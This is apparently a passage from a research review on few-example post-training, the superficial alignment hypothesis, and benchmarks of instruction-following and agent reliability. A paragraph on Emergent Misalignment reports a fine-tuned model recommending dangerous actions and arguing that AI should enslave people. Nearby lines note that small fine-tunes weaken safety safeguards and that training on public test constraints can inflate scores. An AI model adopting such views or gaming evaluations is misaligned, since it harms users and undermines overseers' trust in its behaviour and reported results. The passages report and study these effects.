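Training a model on replies alone doesn't show it which reply belongs to which request, but Hewitt and colleagues found that it had little need to learn this. The base Llama model gave the correct reply to a request a higher probability than a good reply to some other request in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version. So a base model can match replies to requests but doesn't produce them, probably because it gives an even higher probability to other kinds of text, such as another similar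 request. Training on replies raises the probability of replies in general, and the model matches them to requests using its existing knowledge.

The results in the other rows of the table are stranger, because the training examples are poor templates for most replies. A model trained only on poems still mostly writes a recipe when asked for one. Only the models trained on chess failed to generalize, and nearly everything they wrote was a chess game.

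To find out how small a sufficient change could be, Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules by hand and trained nothing. The rules gradually raise the probability of ending the reply, lower the probability of words already used, and change the probability of 15 particular words or symbols by fixed amounts. At each step they multiplied the base model's probability for every possible next word w, given the text x so far, by the probability from the rules:

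$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where Z(x) makes the results add up to 1. Suppose the base model gives 70% to a formatting symbol that would start another request, 20% to a sensible first word and 10% to everything else. If the rules make the symbol a hundred times less likely relative to the rest, the three numbers become 0.7, 20 and 10, and after division by their sum the sensible word has a probability of 65%. With all three rules, Llama-2-7B reached a win rate of 24.4%, about the same as after training on maths problems.

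These models follow instructions in the sense that they answer what the user asked, but their answers can be wrong. One of the narrowly trained models, asked how US states got their names, replied in clear prose that Georgia's came from "the King of Georgia" and Kentucky's from a Colonel James Kent. A few training examples, or three rules, can get a model to write in the form of a helpful answer, but they don't make its facts correct.

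### Where more examples still help

Tasks with a right answer are a harder test of the superficial alignment hypothesis than conversation is. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following, and questions that require several facts. Performance P rose with the number of examples D approximately as a power law:

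$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where b is a constant for a given model and task. If b were 5, for example, ten times as many examples would multiply performance by about 1.6. Such a law has to break down eventually because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but the models kept improving as the sets grew from hundreds of examples to thousands.

The researchers next had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes in mathematics and multi-step questions. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis would predict, while reasoning errors continued to fall with more training. GPT-4o may have mislabeled some reasoning errors, but the accuracy figures don't depend on its labels.

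A direct comparison shows how much style and correctness can diverge. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the thousand LIMA examples and another on a thousand examples of the task being tested. They measured both models' accuracy and had GPT-4o choose between their replies.

| Measure | Copy trained on LIMA examples | Copy trained on task examples |
|---|---|---|
| School maths: correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% |
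| School maths: preferred by the judge | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions: correct answers | 21% | 36% |
| Multi-step questions: preferred by the judge | 20% | 57% |

On school mathematics, the judge nearly always preferred the copy that got less than a third as many answers right. This undermines the original evidence for the hypothesis, which came mostly from preferences. *LIMIT* (2023) had already found a similar mismatch between preferences and test scores. GPT-4 preferred models trained on LIMA's examples to models trained on larger instruction sets, but the LIMA-trained models did worse on standard tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Adding a thousand examples from the larger sets to LIMA's improved results on both measures, so the choice of examples mattered as well as their number.

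Another way to test the hypothesis is to allow only superficial changes and measure how much of the benefit of post-training they deliver. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 2 in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. A language model passes text through many layers, the last of which converts the result into scores for the next word. The researchers kept the base model's other layers fixed and trained only a change to the last one, to match the predictions of the fully post-trained model as closely as possible. Such a change can alter which words the model picks, but not how it processes the text before picking them.

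On tests of safety and toxicity, the last-layer change recovered the whole benefit of post-training. Averaged over two model sizes, it recovered 78% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain in school mathematics. In one example, a customer buys pastries for $204, $160 and $330. The base model simply added the three prices per dozen. With the new last layer, it set out the calculation neatly and got each of the three amounts right, but gave their total as $894. The fully post-trained model gave the correct total, $694, but a reader who checked only the layout would accept either answer.

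### How much information adaptation adds

Defenders and critics of the hypothesis were partly arguing about different claims, because nobody had said exactly what "knowledge" or "superficial" meant. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these words with a quantity. A task, in their definition, consists of possible inputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of a task T at a performance level δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that level with the model's help:

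$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

According to the hypothesis, many useful tasks would require a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

Nobody can compute the shortest program in general, so the researchers looked for short ones that work. Some of their programs contain a few compressed training examples and fine-tune the model on them before it answers. Others contain a small set of additional weights or just a compressed prompt. They tested all three kinds on three open models, using school mathematics, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, a test of instructions whose completion software can check.

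In the paper's best-known result, the 32-billion-parameter model Olmo3 solved 78.4% of the school mathematics problems using a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph. The 151 kilobytes include the script and the examples, weights or prompt inside it. They exclude the model itself, the standard software libraries, and the search that found the program, which drew on much larger sets of training data. The figure therefore measures how much information somebody has to add to the pretrained model, not how much work it takes to find that information.

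Most of the benefit came from a much smaller program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, which was enough to score 72.2%. None of the unadapted models scored above 29.6%. Going from 545 bytes to 151 kilobytes, about 277 times as much added information, raised the score by 6.2 percentage points to 78.4%. The largest programs tested did not substantially improve on that score.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this pattern to answer the critics. They argue that the gains Raghavendra and colleagues found from more examples don't refute the hypothesis, because high performance can require much more information than moderate performance. They also see no reason to count only last-layer changes as superficial, since other short programs do better. These replies are fair, but they weaken the original claim. The same task can count as superficially learned at 72% but not at 99%, and a user who wants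 confidence in completion cares about the higher level.

Their comparison of models before and after post-training also shows how much post-training can do. Before post-training, the best mathematics score they could reach with the small model SmolLM3 was 58.4%, and the score levelled off only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, the model reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly changed the score. Part of this improvement may come from familiarity with the test, because the developers had included its training problems in post-training.

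The definition covers one task at a time and requires a known distribution of inputs and a known scoring rule, which an unlimited range of requests doesn't have. A short program for school mathematics is evidence that the pretrained model contains a lot of usable mathematics, but it doesn't show how often the model will reconcile invoices correctly.

### Reasoning and agency from few examples

A small training set can improve a model even at hard mathematics, which seemed the least likely subject for it. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 difficult problems with detailed solutions. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. Training the same model on 100,000 less carefully selected examples instead lowered the score to 6.5%. Among models trained on the same 500 problems, the one given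 the best-explained solutions scored about 15 percentage points higher on the AIME than the one given the sketchiest.

The effect depended heavily on what the model had already learned. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and design, on the same 817 examples, it scored only 10.0%. They attribute the difference to the better mathematical and programming text in the newer model's pretraining. This is some of the clearest evidence that the examples draw on an existing ability.

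The training also drew on much more than 817 examples. Ye and colleagues selected the problems from tens of millions of candidates, using other models to discard the easy ones. Some of the solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, which had been trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. The model that Ye and colleagues fine-tuned had already been through ordinary post-training. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, similarly fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning. They could also make it reason for longer by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, which raised its AIME score from 50% to 57%. In the later version, s1.1, reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 replaced reasoning from Google's Gemini, according to the review *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). The small sets thus pass on some of what larger models learned from far more training.

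Reinforcement learning can use even fewer problems, because the model generates its own attempts. In *LIMR* (2025), 1,389 selected problems worked at least as well as the full set of 8,523. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem about the wind pressure on a sail in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025). The model attempted the problem 1,024 times at each training step and was rewarded whenever its answer matched the stored one. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 74.0%, close to the 75.2% after training on 1,209 problems.

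The sail problem can't have taught the model much mathematics. The stored answer, 12.8, was slightly wrong. The correct value is about 12.7, which the model already gave in 57.8% of attempts before training. Within 100 training steps, the model got the problem right nearly every time, yet its scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand steps. Late in training, its reasoning on the sail problem turned into multilingual gibberish around the correct calculation, while its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate.

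Further experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that much of the gain came from the model learning to give a final answer in the expected form, which it often failed to do before training. The researchers say this may explain most of the improvement from some training problems. When they replaced the stored answer with 929725, which the model almost never produced and so could hardly be rewarded for, the score still rose from 36% to 64.4%. With the stored answer of 12.8, it reached 74.8%. Some of that difference was therefore due to the reward, but most of the rise did not depend on it.

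These results also depend heavily on one family of models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5's pretraining data probably contained problems from popular mathematics tests, including MATH500 and the AIME. A small amount of further training might then help the model recall answers from that data. The paper notes that the large gains seldom carry over to models such as Llama. Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Training on the same single problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's MATH500 score only from 40.8% to 45.8%, and its average over six tests by 1.5 points.

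Contamination probably doesn't explain all of the gains. Ye and colleagues reduced the risk of contamination by building some tests from recent Chinese examinations. On a 2024 school competition, their model's score rose from 27.3% to 75.4%, although its training examples contained no Chinese. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found large gains from very short programs in Olmo3 and SmolLM3, which are outside the Qwen family. The more cautious reading is that small training sets can bring out a good deal of ability the model already had, and that the size of the published gains depends on the model, the test and how badly the model formatted its answers beforehand.

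Agents are closer to the finance manager's case. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained the 355-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5 on just 78 examples of software and research work. Each example was a long record of GPT-5 and a doctoral student using tools to work through a request, and the researchers repeated each job until it succeeded. On AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks, the model's average score rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Training the same model on 10,000 examples from another set raised the score only to 47.8%.

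The improvement was much smaller elsewhere. Xiao and colleagues report a large gain in an average over other tests, but that average includes AgencyBench itself. On the seven remaining measures, the mean rose from 42.1% to 45.6%. Without the command-line tools used in training, the mean rose by about one point, and success at simulated retail customer service fell from 52.6% to 49.1%. The training requests also resembled AgencyBench's tasks. The paper's example request, for a Gomoku board game with an increasingly skilled computer opponent, closely matches one of the ten test tasks. The 78 examples evidently taught or elicited useful working habits for this kind of project, but there is little sign that they made the model better at completing tasks in general.

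Even on AgencyBench, the trained model completed only 74.6% of requests within three rounds, although every job in the records it learned from had ended in success.

### Why breadth is not a guarantee

Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model on the same thousand examples, in different random orders. Both match invoices to payments equally well, but only one flags a delivery that was billed twice. If the training examples contained no double billings, no example directly corrected how either copy handles one, and the two would score equally on a test without double billings.

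D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained sets of models that differed only in their random starting point. The models in a set did almost equally well on ordinary test data but could differ considerably under changed conditions. Systems that detected eye disease, for instance, varied much more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The training examples had not determined how a model should handle those images, so its behavior on them depended on the random starting point.

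As in the no-free-lunch example, many rules for following instructions fit the same thousand replies, and pretraining favours the sensible ones without narrowing them down to one. The usual measure of training progress, how well the model predicts held-out text, may not identify the best version either. Zhou and colleagues found that LIMA's replies improved as these predictions got worse, so they chose which version to keep by its performance on 50 development prompts.

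Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behavior on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples whose replies contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave some alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending dangerous actions or arguing that AI should enslave people. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were of this kind. The effect did not appear when the requests in the training data instead asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The training code was equally insecure in both cases, so the model must have learned something about the kind of assistant that would write it unasked.

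The poem-trained models, by contrast, went on writing ordinary recipes. Narrow training left their behavior on very different tasks mostly sensible, but in the other case it made some of that behavior hostile. Nobody could have predicted either outcome from the subject of the examples alone.

Safety behavior seems especially easy to disturb. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples compromised a model's safeguards. In their own tests, training Llama-2-7B on the LIMA examples raised its rate of harmful replies to dangerous requests from 66% to 84%, presumably because it had become better at doing what users asked. Hewitt and colleagues advise anyone who adapts a model to one task to test it as thoroughly as they would a general chatbot. If the wholesaler's supplier fine-tunes the agent to handle credit notes better, it should also recheck how the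 agent handles invoices and payments.

### Eliciting an ability, teaching one and testing one

Training elicits an ability when it makes a model succeed more often at a task it could already do some of the time. The sail problem is a clear case, because the model answered correctly in more than half its attempts before this training. Its pass@k was already high, and training raised its pass@1. Elicitation can take little training, but it can't add abilities the model didn't gain in pretraining, as the results with the older Qwen model showed.

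Training teaches a model something when the model ends up with knowledge or skills it could not have had before, and the simplest example is facts about recent events. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after a model's pretraining data ended, and found that suitable post-training helped the model absorb such facts and use them in multi-step answers. Many improvements are harder to classify. A model that reasons better after 5,000 examples than after 100 may have learned new methods or become more reliable at using old ones, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both possibilities.

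A user needs to know the rate at which the model completes tasks like hers, but often doesn't need to know which of the two occurred. That rate can't be inferred from the number of training examples or the training method. Rewording a request can change it, and so can training with a reward from a faulty checker. It has to be measured in checked trials. Zhou and colleagues, for example, tested their model on 20 prompts with no related training example, and four of the replies failed. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of about 6% to 44%.

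## Whether models follow the same instruction in different words

One month the finance manager asks for the unmatched invoices "in no more than 200 words", and the next month for the invoices that have no payment, "200 words at most". She wants the same thing both times and expects equally good lists. Researchers can test whether a model would produce them by using several wordings of one request and a checker so simple that nobody disputes its results. They have built such tests for single replies, which the model writes without tools.

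### Instructions that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a test of instruction following that avoids slow human reviewers and fallible model judges. It uses only instructions that a short program can check. The 25 types include staying above or below a given word count, avoiding certain words or all commas, replying entirely in one language, and ending with an exact phrase.

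To build the test, the researchers attached one to three of these instructions at random to ordinary requests. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, then edited every prompt by hand, ending with 541 prompts. Without the rewording, a model could have scored high just by handling one particular phrasing well.

Even simple checks can go wrong. If a user asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake", a model may put that sentence in bold, and a program that looks for the exact characters will fail the email because of the extra asterisks. IFEval therefore has a loose score as well as a strict one. For the loose score, the program checks the original reply and seven versions made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and it passes the reply if any version passes. The email about the cake now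 passes, but so can a reply that was over the word limit until the program cut its first line.

In November 2023, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring. The strict figure for Google's smaller PaLM 2 S was 43.1%.

The program checks only the listed instructions. One prompt is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, with a limit of 487 words on the answer. The sample reply names John Gamgee, London and 1876. It passes because it is short enough, and it would have passed with any other name.

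### Why high scores stopped being informative

Two years later the best models had almost no room left to improve on the test. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, measured 95.9% for GPT-5. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 at 94.0% each. With 541 prompts, sampling error at that level is about two percentage points either way, so the test can hardly rank these models. Some of the remaining failures also came from flaws in the test. Dong and colleagues found that many of the original prompts were flawed or ambiguous, and corrected them before running their own experiments.

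A score can also rise without the model getting better at following instructions in general. IFEval's prompts are public, and a program that counts words in a test can just as easily compute rewards in training. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), which extends such tests to images and to Chinese, cites several projects that used reinforcement learning with checkable rewards to make models follow precise instructions. A model trained this way may learn to follow IFEval's 25 types of instruction very well but still follow other types less reliably.

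Testing whether a model has only learned particular constraints requires new ones. IFBench, which Pyatkin and colleagues published in 2025, has 58 new types of constraint and a program to check each. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes IFBench as more challenging than IFEval. A model that does well on IFEval and badly on IFBench may have learned IFEval's constraints, although the new ones may also be harder for any model.

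Training experiments also give reason to doubt that the skill transfers easily. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared models trained on small, carefully selected sets of examples with models trained on the full collection. The selected sets improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but models trained on the full collection did best on IFEval, which tests whether models follow exact constraints. LIMA showed that a thousand good examples can teach a model to answer helpfully, but following exact constraints seems to depend more on how many kinds of instruction the examples cover.

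### Ten versions of one request

Dong and colleagues began with a small experiment on response length. They took 48 IFEval prompts that set a word count, varied the count from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, and put "at least", "at most" or "around" before it. They gave the resulting 10,944 prompts to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made many replies fail, even though the second limit is looser.

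For the main test, IFEval++, they had a language model write nine "cousin prompts" for each of the 541 originals, three of each kind:

- A rephrased prompt asks for the same thing in other words. "Write a blog post" about sleeping well becomes a request for a blog-style article, still of at least 400 words.
- A prompt with a distractor adds a compatible demand, such as a blank line between paragraphs. The program ignores this demand and checks only the original ones.
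- A reconfigured prompt changes a detail of the constraint or the task. At least 400 words might become around 450, and the program then checks for the new number.

A model that writes test prompts will sometimes write impossible ones, so the researchers had GPT-5-mini screen each cousin prompt. They gave it the code of the checking programs so it could compare each prompt's instructions with what the programs tested. To measure how much this screening missed, they planted errors in 3,000 further prompts, and GPT-5-mini caught 2,997.

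The researchers' measure, reliable@10, is the share of the 541 groups in which the model passes the original prompt and all nine cousins. It resembles pass^k but varies the prompt instead of repeating it. By default, they used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next piece of text, so chance explains little of the difference in results between cousins.

They tested 46 models, 20 proprietary and 26 open. The table lists the strongest model of each group and the two models with the largest relative drops. In each middle column, a model gets credit only if it succeeds on the original prompt and on all three cousins of one kind.

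| Model | Original only | With rephrasings | With distractors | With reconfigured prompts | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

Dong and colleagues stress the fall from the second column to the last, a relative drop of 18.3% for GPT-5 and 61.8% for Qwen3-0.6B. Much of this drop comes simply from requiring a model to pass all ten prompts. A model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt would pass all ten only 66% of the time, even if no wording were harder than any other. GPT-5 did better than that because its failures cluster in certain groups.

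The last column also mixes rewording with real changes to the request. For example, "around 450 words" is a different and harder instruction than "at least 400". The column for rephrasings is the best evidence on whether models follow the same instruction in different words. In 5.5% of groups, about 30 of the 541, GPT-5 satisfied the original prompt but failed at least one of three rewordings that asked for the same thing. For Qwen3-0.6B the figure was 16.6%, which is more than a quarter of the groups where it satisfied the original. I consider GPT-5's rate a small but real defect, because the user can't know which wording will fail.

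Accuracy on the original prompts is an imperfect guide to consistency. Google's Gemma-3-IT-27B ranked 17th among the open models on IFEval, with 84.3%, but 7th on reliable@10. The model ranked just below it on reliable@10 had passed 88.4% of the original prompts.

### Which remedies helped

It would help to know in advance which prompts a model will get wrong. Dong and colleagues asked two small Qwen models to rate, from 0 to 9, their confidence that they would follow each prompt. These ratings were hardly better than chance at separating successes from failures, scoring 0.55 for one model and 0.52 for the other, where 0.5 is chance. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activations before the reply began scored 0.76 on both. That is useful for research, but given one success and one failure, the classifier would still rank them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

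Further training helped only when the examples were close to the test. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the general Alpaca examples, its reliability fell slightly. When they trained it on new cousins of the IFEval prompts, with replies that had passed the check, reliable@10 rose steadily to more than 45%. They removed only exact duplicates of the test prompts from the training data, so this gain is weak evidence of better reliability on other kinds of instructions.

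More reasoning before the reply usually helped, especially for GPT-5-mini, though it made Qwen3-32B less reliable. The largest improvement came from rejection sampling, in which the model writes several replies and a program keeps one that passes its checks. If each reply has a 90% chance of following its prompt, a model that writes one reply per prompt gets all ten prompts right 35% of the time. With three independent replies per prompt and a program that checks them without error, that rises to 99%. In the experiments, the small Qwen3-4B overtook Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with three replies per prompt, and the gains levelled off at around twelve.

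This remedy is practical wherever software can check the requirement. Anyone who builds a tool with a strict word limit should have a program count the words and ask for another reply if there are too many. Dong and colleagues warn that the remedy may not work for tasks that lack such a program, and the manager choosing among eight spreadsheets has no program to check the choice.

### Easy questions, sixteen correct answers

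IFEval's constraints are rather artificial, and most of the models that Dong and colleagues tested are no longer the strongest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind published on 24 November, describes a newer test of 544 elementary questions, some with images. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with a seed question and three close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

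The main measure, family pass^4, requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly in four attempts each, sixteen correct answers in all. The testers sampled each question six times, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the technology site Paktechstan. Suppose a model answers the mug family correctly in 23 of the 24 samples and miscounts once. Its success rate on single attempts is 96%, and it has solved every question at least once. But only five of the 15 ways to choose four of its six attempts at the missed question leave out the error. If the testers average over these choices, as evaluators commonly do for pass^k, the family scores one third.

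The published scores fit this reading. The top score, 92.4%, doesn't match any whole number of complete families out of 136, since 125 would give 91.9% and 126 would give 92.6%.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, and all had a family pass@4, which measures success at least once, of 100%. Their family pass^4 ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. The lowest family pass^4 among the 18 was 18.6%, but that model still solved more than 98% of families at least once. Faisal identifies the leader as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with 97.8% on single attempts. Sixteen independent attempts at that rate would all succeed only 70% of the time, which is below Astra's family pass^4, so its errors, like GPT-5's, are concentrated in a few places.

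Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of all wrong answers to visual perception, and found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. The leading models are thus probably more consistent on written instructions than their overall scores suggest. This is less reassuring for a wholesaler whose invoices arrive as scans.

The exam is harder than everyday use because of how the researchers chose its questions. They kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if a failure would look absurd to a person. Choosing questions this way helps to find weaknesses but is a poor way to estimate how often they occur. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that tests that represent the intended use may find fewer unknown faults but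 give stronger evidence of reliability. A score of 92.4% therefore doesn't mean that Astra will fail at 7.6% of simple jobs.

Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters had correctly answered each seed question in the final set, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models score higher than that. The raters were not asked for sixteen correct answers in a row, but someone who made independent errors at their rate would manage it about one time in five.

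The Italian outlet LSDI (2026) points out that this is Google DeepMind's own exam, not an independent evaluation. Google's models are among those tested, and the company holds the 432 unpublished questions. The results don't look like favouritism, since an OpenAI model leads and, by Faisal's account, the 80.5% is the score of Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon. The selection of questions may even have worked against Google. Of the five models used to pick them, two were Gemini, two were Claude and only one came from OpenAI, so the exam may contain more of the questions that trouble Gemini and Claude. An outside group could settle this by testing the models on its own questions.

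Models are becoming more consistent, though it is hard to say how fast. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the previous six months but gives no figure. Some of that progress would have appeared even without better models, because the questions were chosen from ones that models had failed. A model that failed a question once in four attempts may have been unlucky, and would tend to do better the next time. IFEval++ wasn't built from failures, and scores on it have clearly improved. OpenAI's models went from 27.9% with GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 to 78.4% with GPT-5, and Meta's Llama rose from 57.1% in version 3.1 to 71.0% in version 3.3, both with 70 billion parameters.

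### A wrong reply or another reading

A reply can fail a check without being wrong. Zhou and colleagues, who built IFEval, left out requests such as "write with a funny tone" because people disagree about what satisfies them, but checkable instructions can also be ambiguous. Checking "around 450 words" requires a tolerance that the user never gave. Another IFEval instruction tells the model to repeat the request before answering it, and the prompt includes a note that this instruction isn't part of the text to repeat. Without that note, a model that repeated everything would fail even though it had followed a sensible reading of the prompt.

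Anthropic's two-expert standard is also useful for judging single replies. A reply is wrong if two careful readers who see only the request would both reject it. If they would disagree, the request is ambiguous, and the model helps most by stating which reading it followed. By this standard, a model that reads an ambiguous request one way in January and another in February is inconsistent, which may well annoy the user, but neither reply is necessarily wrong.

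No reply can fully satisfy instructions that conflict. IFEval excludes illogical combinations like these, so a high score is no evidence that a model handles conflicts well. Suppose the finance manager wants every unmatched invoice listed with its supplier, date and amount, in at most 50 words, and there are thirty of them. It would serve her if the reply ran over the limit and explained why, or if it listed the largest few and said how many it left out. A list of eight invoices that doesn't mention the others is wrong, because she will assume it is complete. But a program that counts words would pass that list and fail the reply that ran over the limit.

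Most requests contain nothing for such a program to count. "Reconcile these two records" sets no word limit and forbids no commas, and the manager cares whether the matches are right. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that neither IFEval nor IFEval++ assesses the task itself, but argue that a model must meet the stated constraints to follow the whole prompt. That is fair, but it means that these tests can more easily show that a model is unreliable than that it is reliable. Zhao accepts a benchmark as evidence of reliability if its scope and sampling match the intended use, or if someone can justify the connection between them. A test that matched the wholesaler's use would include its own suppliers' invoices and the various ways its staff phrase the request, and a bookkeeper would mark the results.

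## How often agents finish the same task every time

A finance manager needs a correct reconciliation every month, but an agent that gets September's right may get October's wrong even when the work is no harder. An average success rate doesn't show this inconsistency, so researchers run agents on the same task several times.

### Eight attempts at one request

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench in 2024 because a shop needs its agent to handle every return correctly, whereas a programmer can test several candidate programs and keep one that works.

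In one of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, a simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes only if the return of the bottle is the sole change to the database and the agent's messages contain both 54.04 and 41.64. A language model plays the customer and phrases her messages differently each time, while the starting database and the right outcome stay the same. Pass^k on τ-bench therefore measures how well an agent handles both ordinary variation in a conversation and the randomness in its own output.

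GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was only about 25%. If every attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. So GPT-4o was fairly dependable on a minority of the tasks, but its average success rate doesn't show which ones.

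### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeating an identical task doesn't reveal every way an agent can be unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues drew on aviation, nuclear power and the car industry to divide reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when nothing has changed. Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user rewords the request. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how often it breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

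The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files, and the airline part of τ-bench. They included only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off random sampling, so the remaining differences between attempts came from sources such as rounding errors and server load.

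Outcome consistency is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks, where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if all five fail, because the researchers wanted to measure consistency separately from ability. An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, and the researchers corrected it after four readers pointed out the mistake.

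To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after every task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. For calibration, they sorted the N ratings into bins and compared the average confidence c̄ in each bin b with the success rate ȳ of the n tasks in it. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between the two:

$$\text{calibration} = 1-\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|\bar{y}_b-\bar{c}_b|.$$

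Suppose an agent reports confidence of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% on four jobs and fails only the second. If all four ratings fall in one bin, the average confidence and the success rate are both 75%, so calibration is a perfect 1. But only one of the three successful jobs has a higher confidence rating than the failed one, so discrimination (the share of success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher rating) is one third, which is worse than guessing. A manager who reviewed the two jobs with the lowest confidence would check two correct results and miss the error.

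The overall score uses the Brier score for predictability, calculated as 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result. For the four jobs, this gives 0.775. An agent that reported 75% confidence on all of them would score higher, at 0.81, although its identical ratings would not help anyone choose which job to review.

Robustness is an agent's success rate under a changed condition, such as a rewording, divided by its normal success rate, and it is capped at 1. An agent that completes 70% of tasks normally and 63% after a rewording scores 0.9. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. An agent that breaks a rule in 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.97, which looks reassuring. The overall score is the plain average of the other three dimensions and excludes safety.

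Across the two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, perhaps because an airline's booking tools give an agent fewer ways to go wrong than the open web does. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with failing tools, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, which fits Dong and colleagues' findings on single replies.

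Recent models were also better calibrated. On GAIA, however, their discrimination, or ability to tell their successes from their failures, didn't improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the newest models. An agent can therefore estimate how often it succeeds accurately without being able to identify which tasks it failed. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

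### Whether the overall score depends on its weights

An average of three dimensions invites the objection that other weights would have produced another result. The leaderboard on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives enough detail to test this. It covers the same 15 models, the newest of which are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Six of its rows are enough to show the pattern:

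| Place | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | All consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 79.0% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
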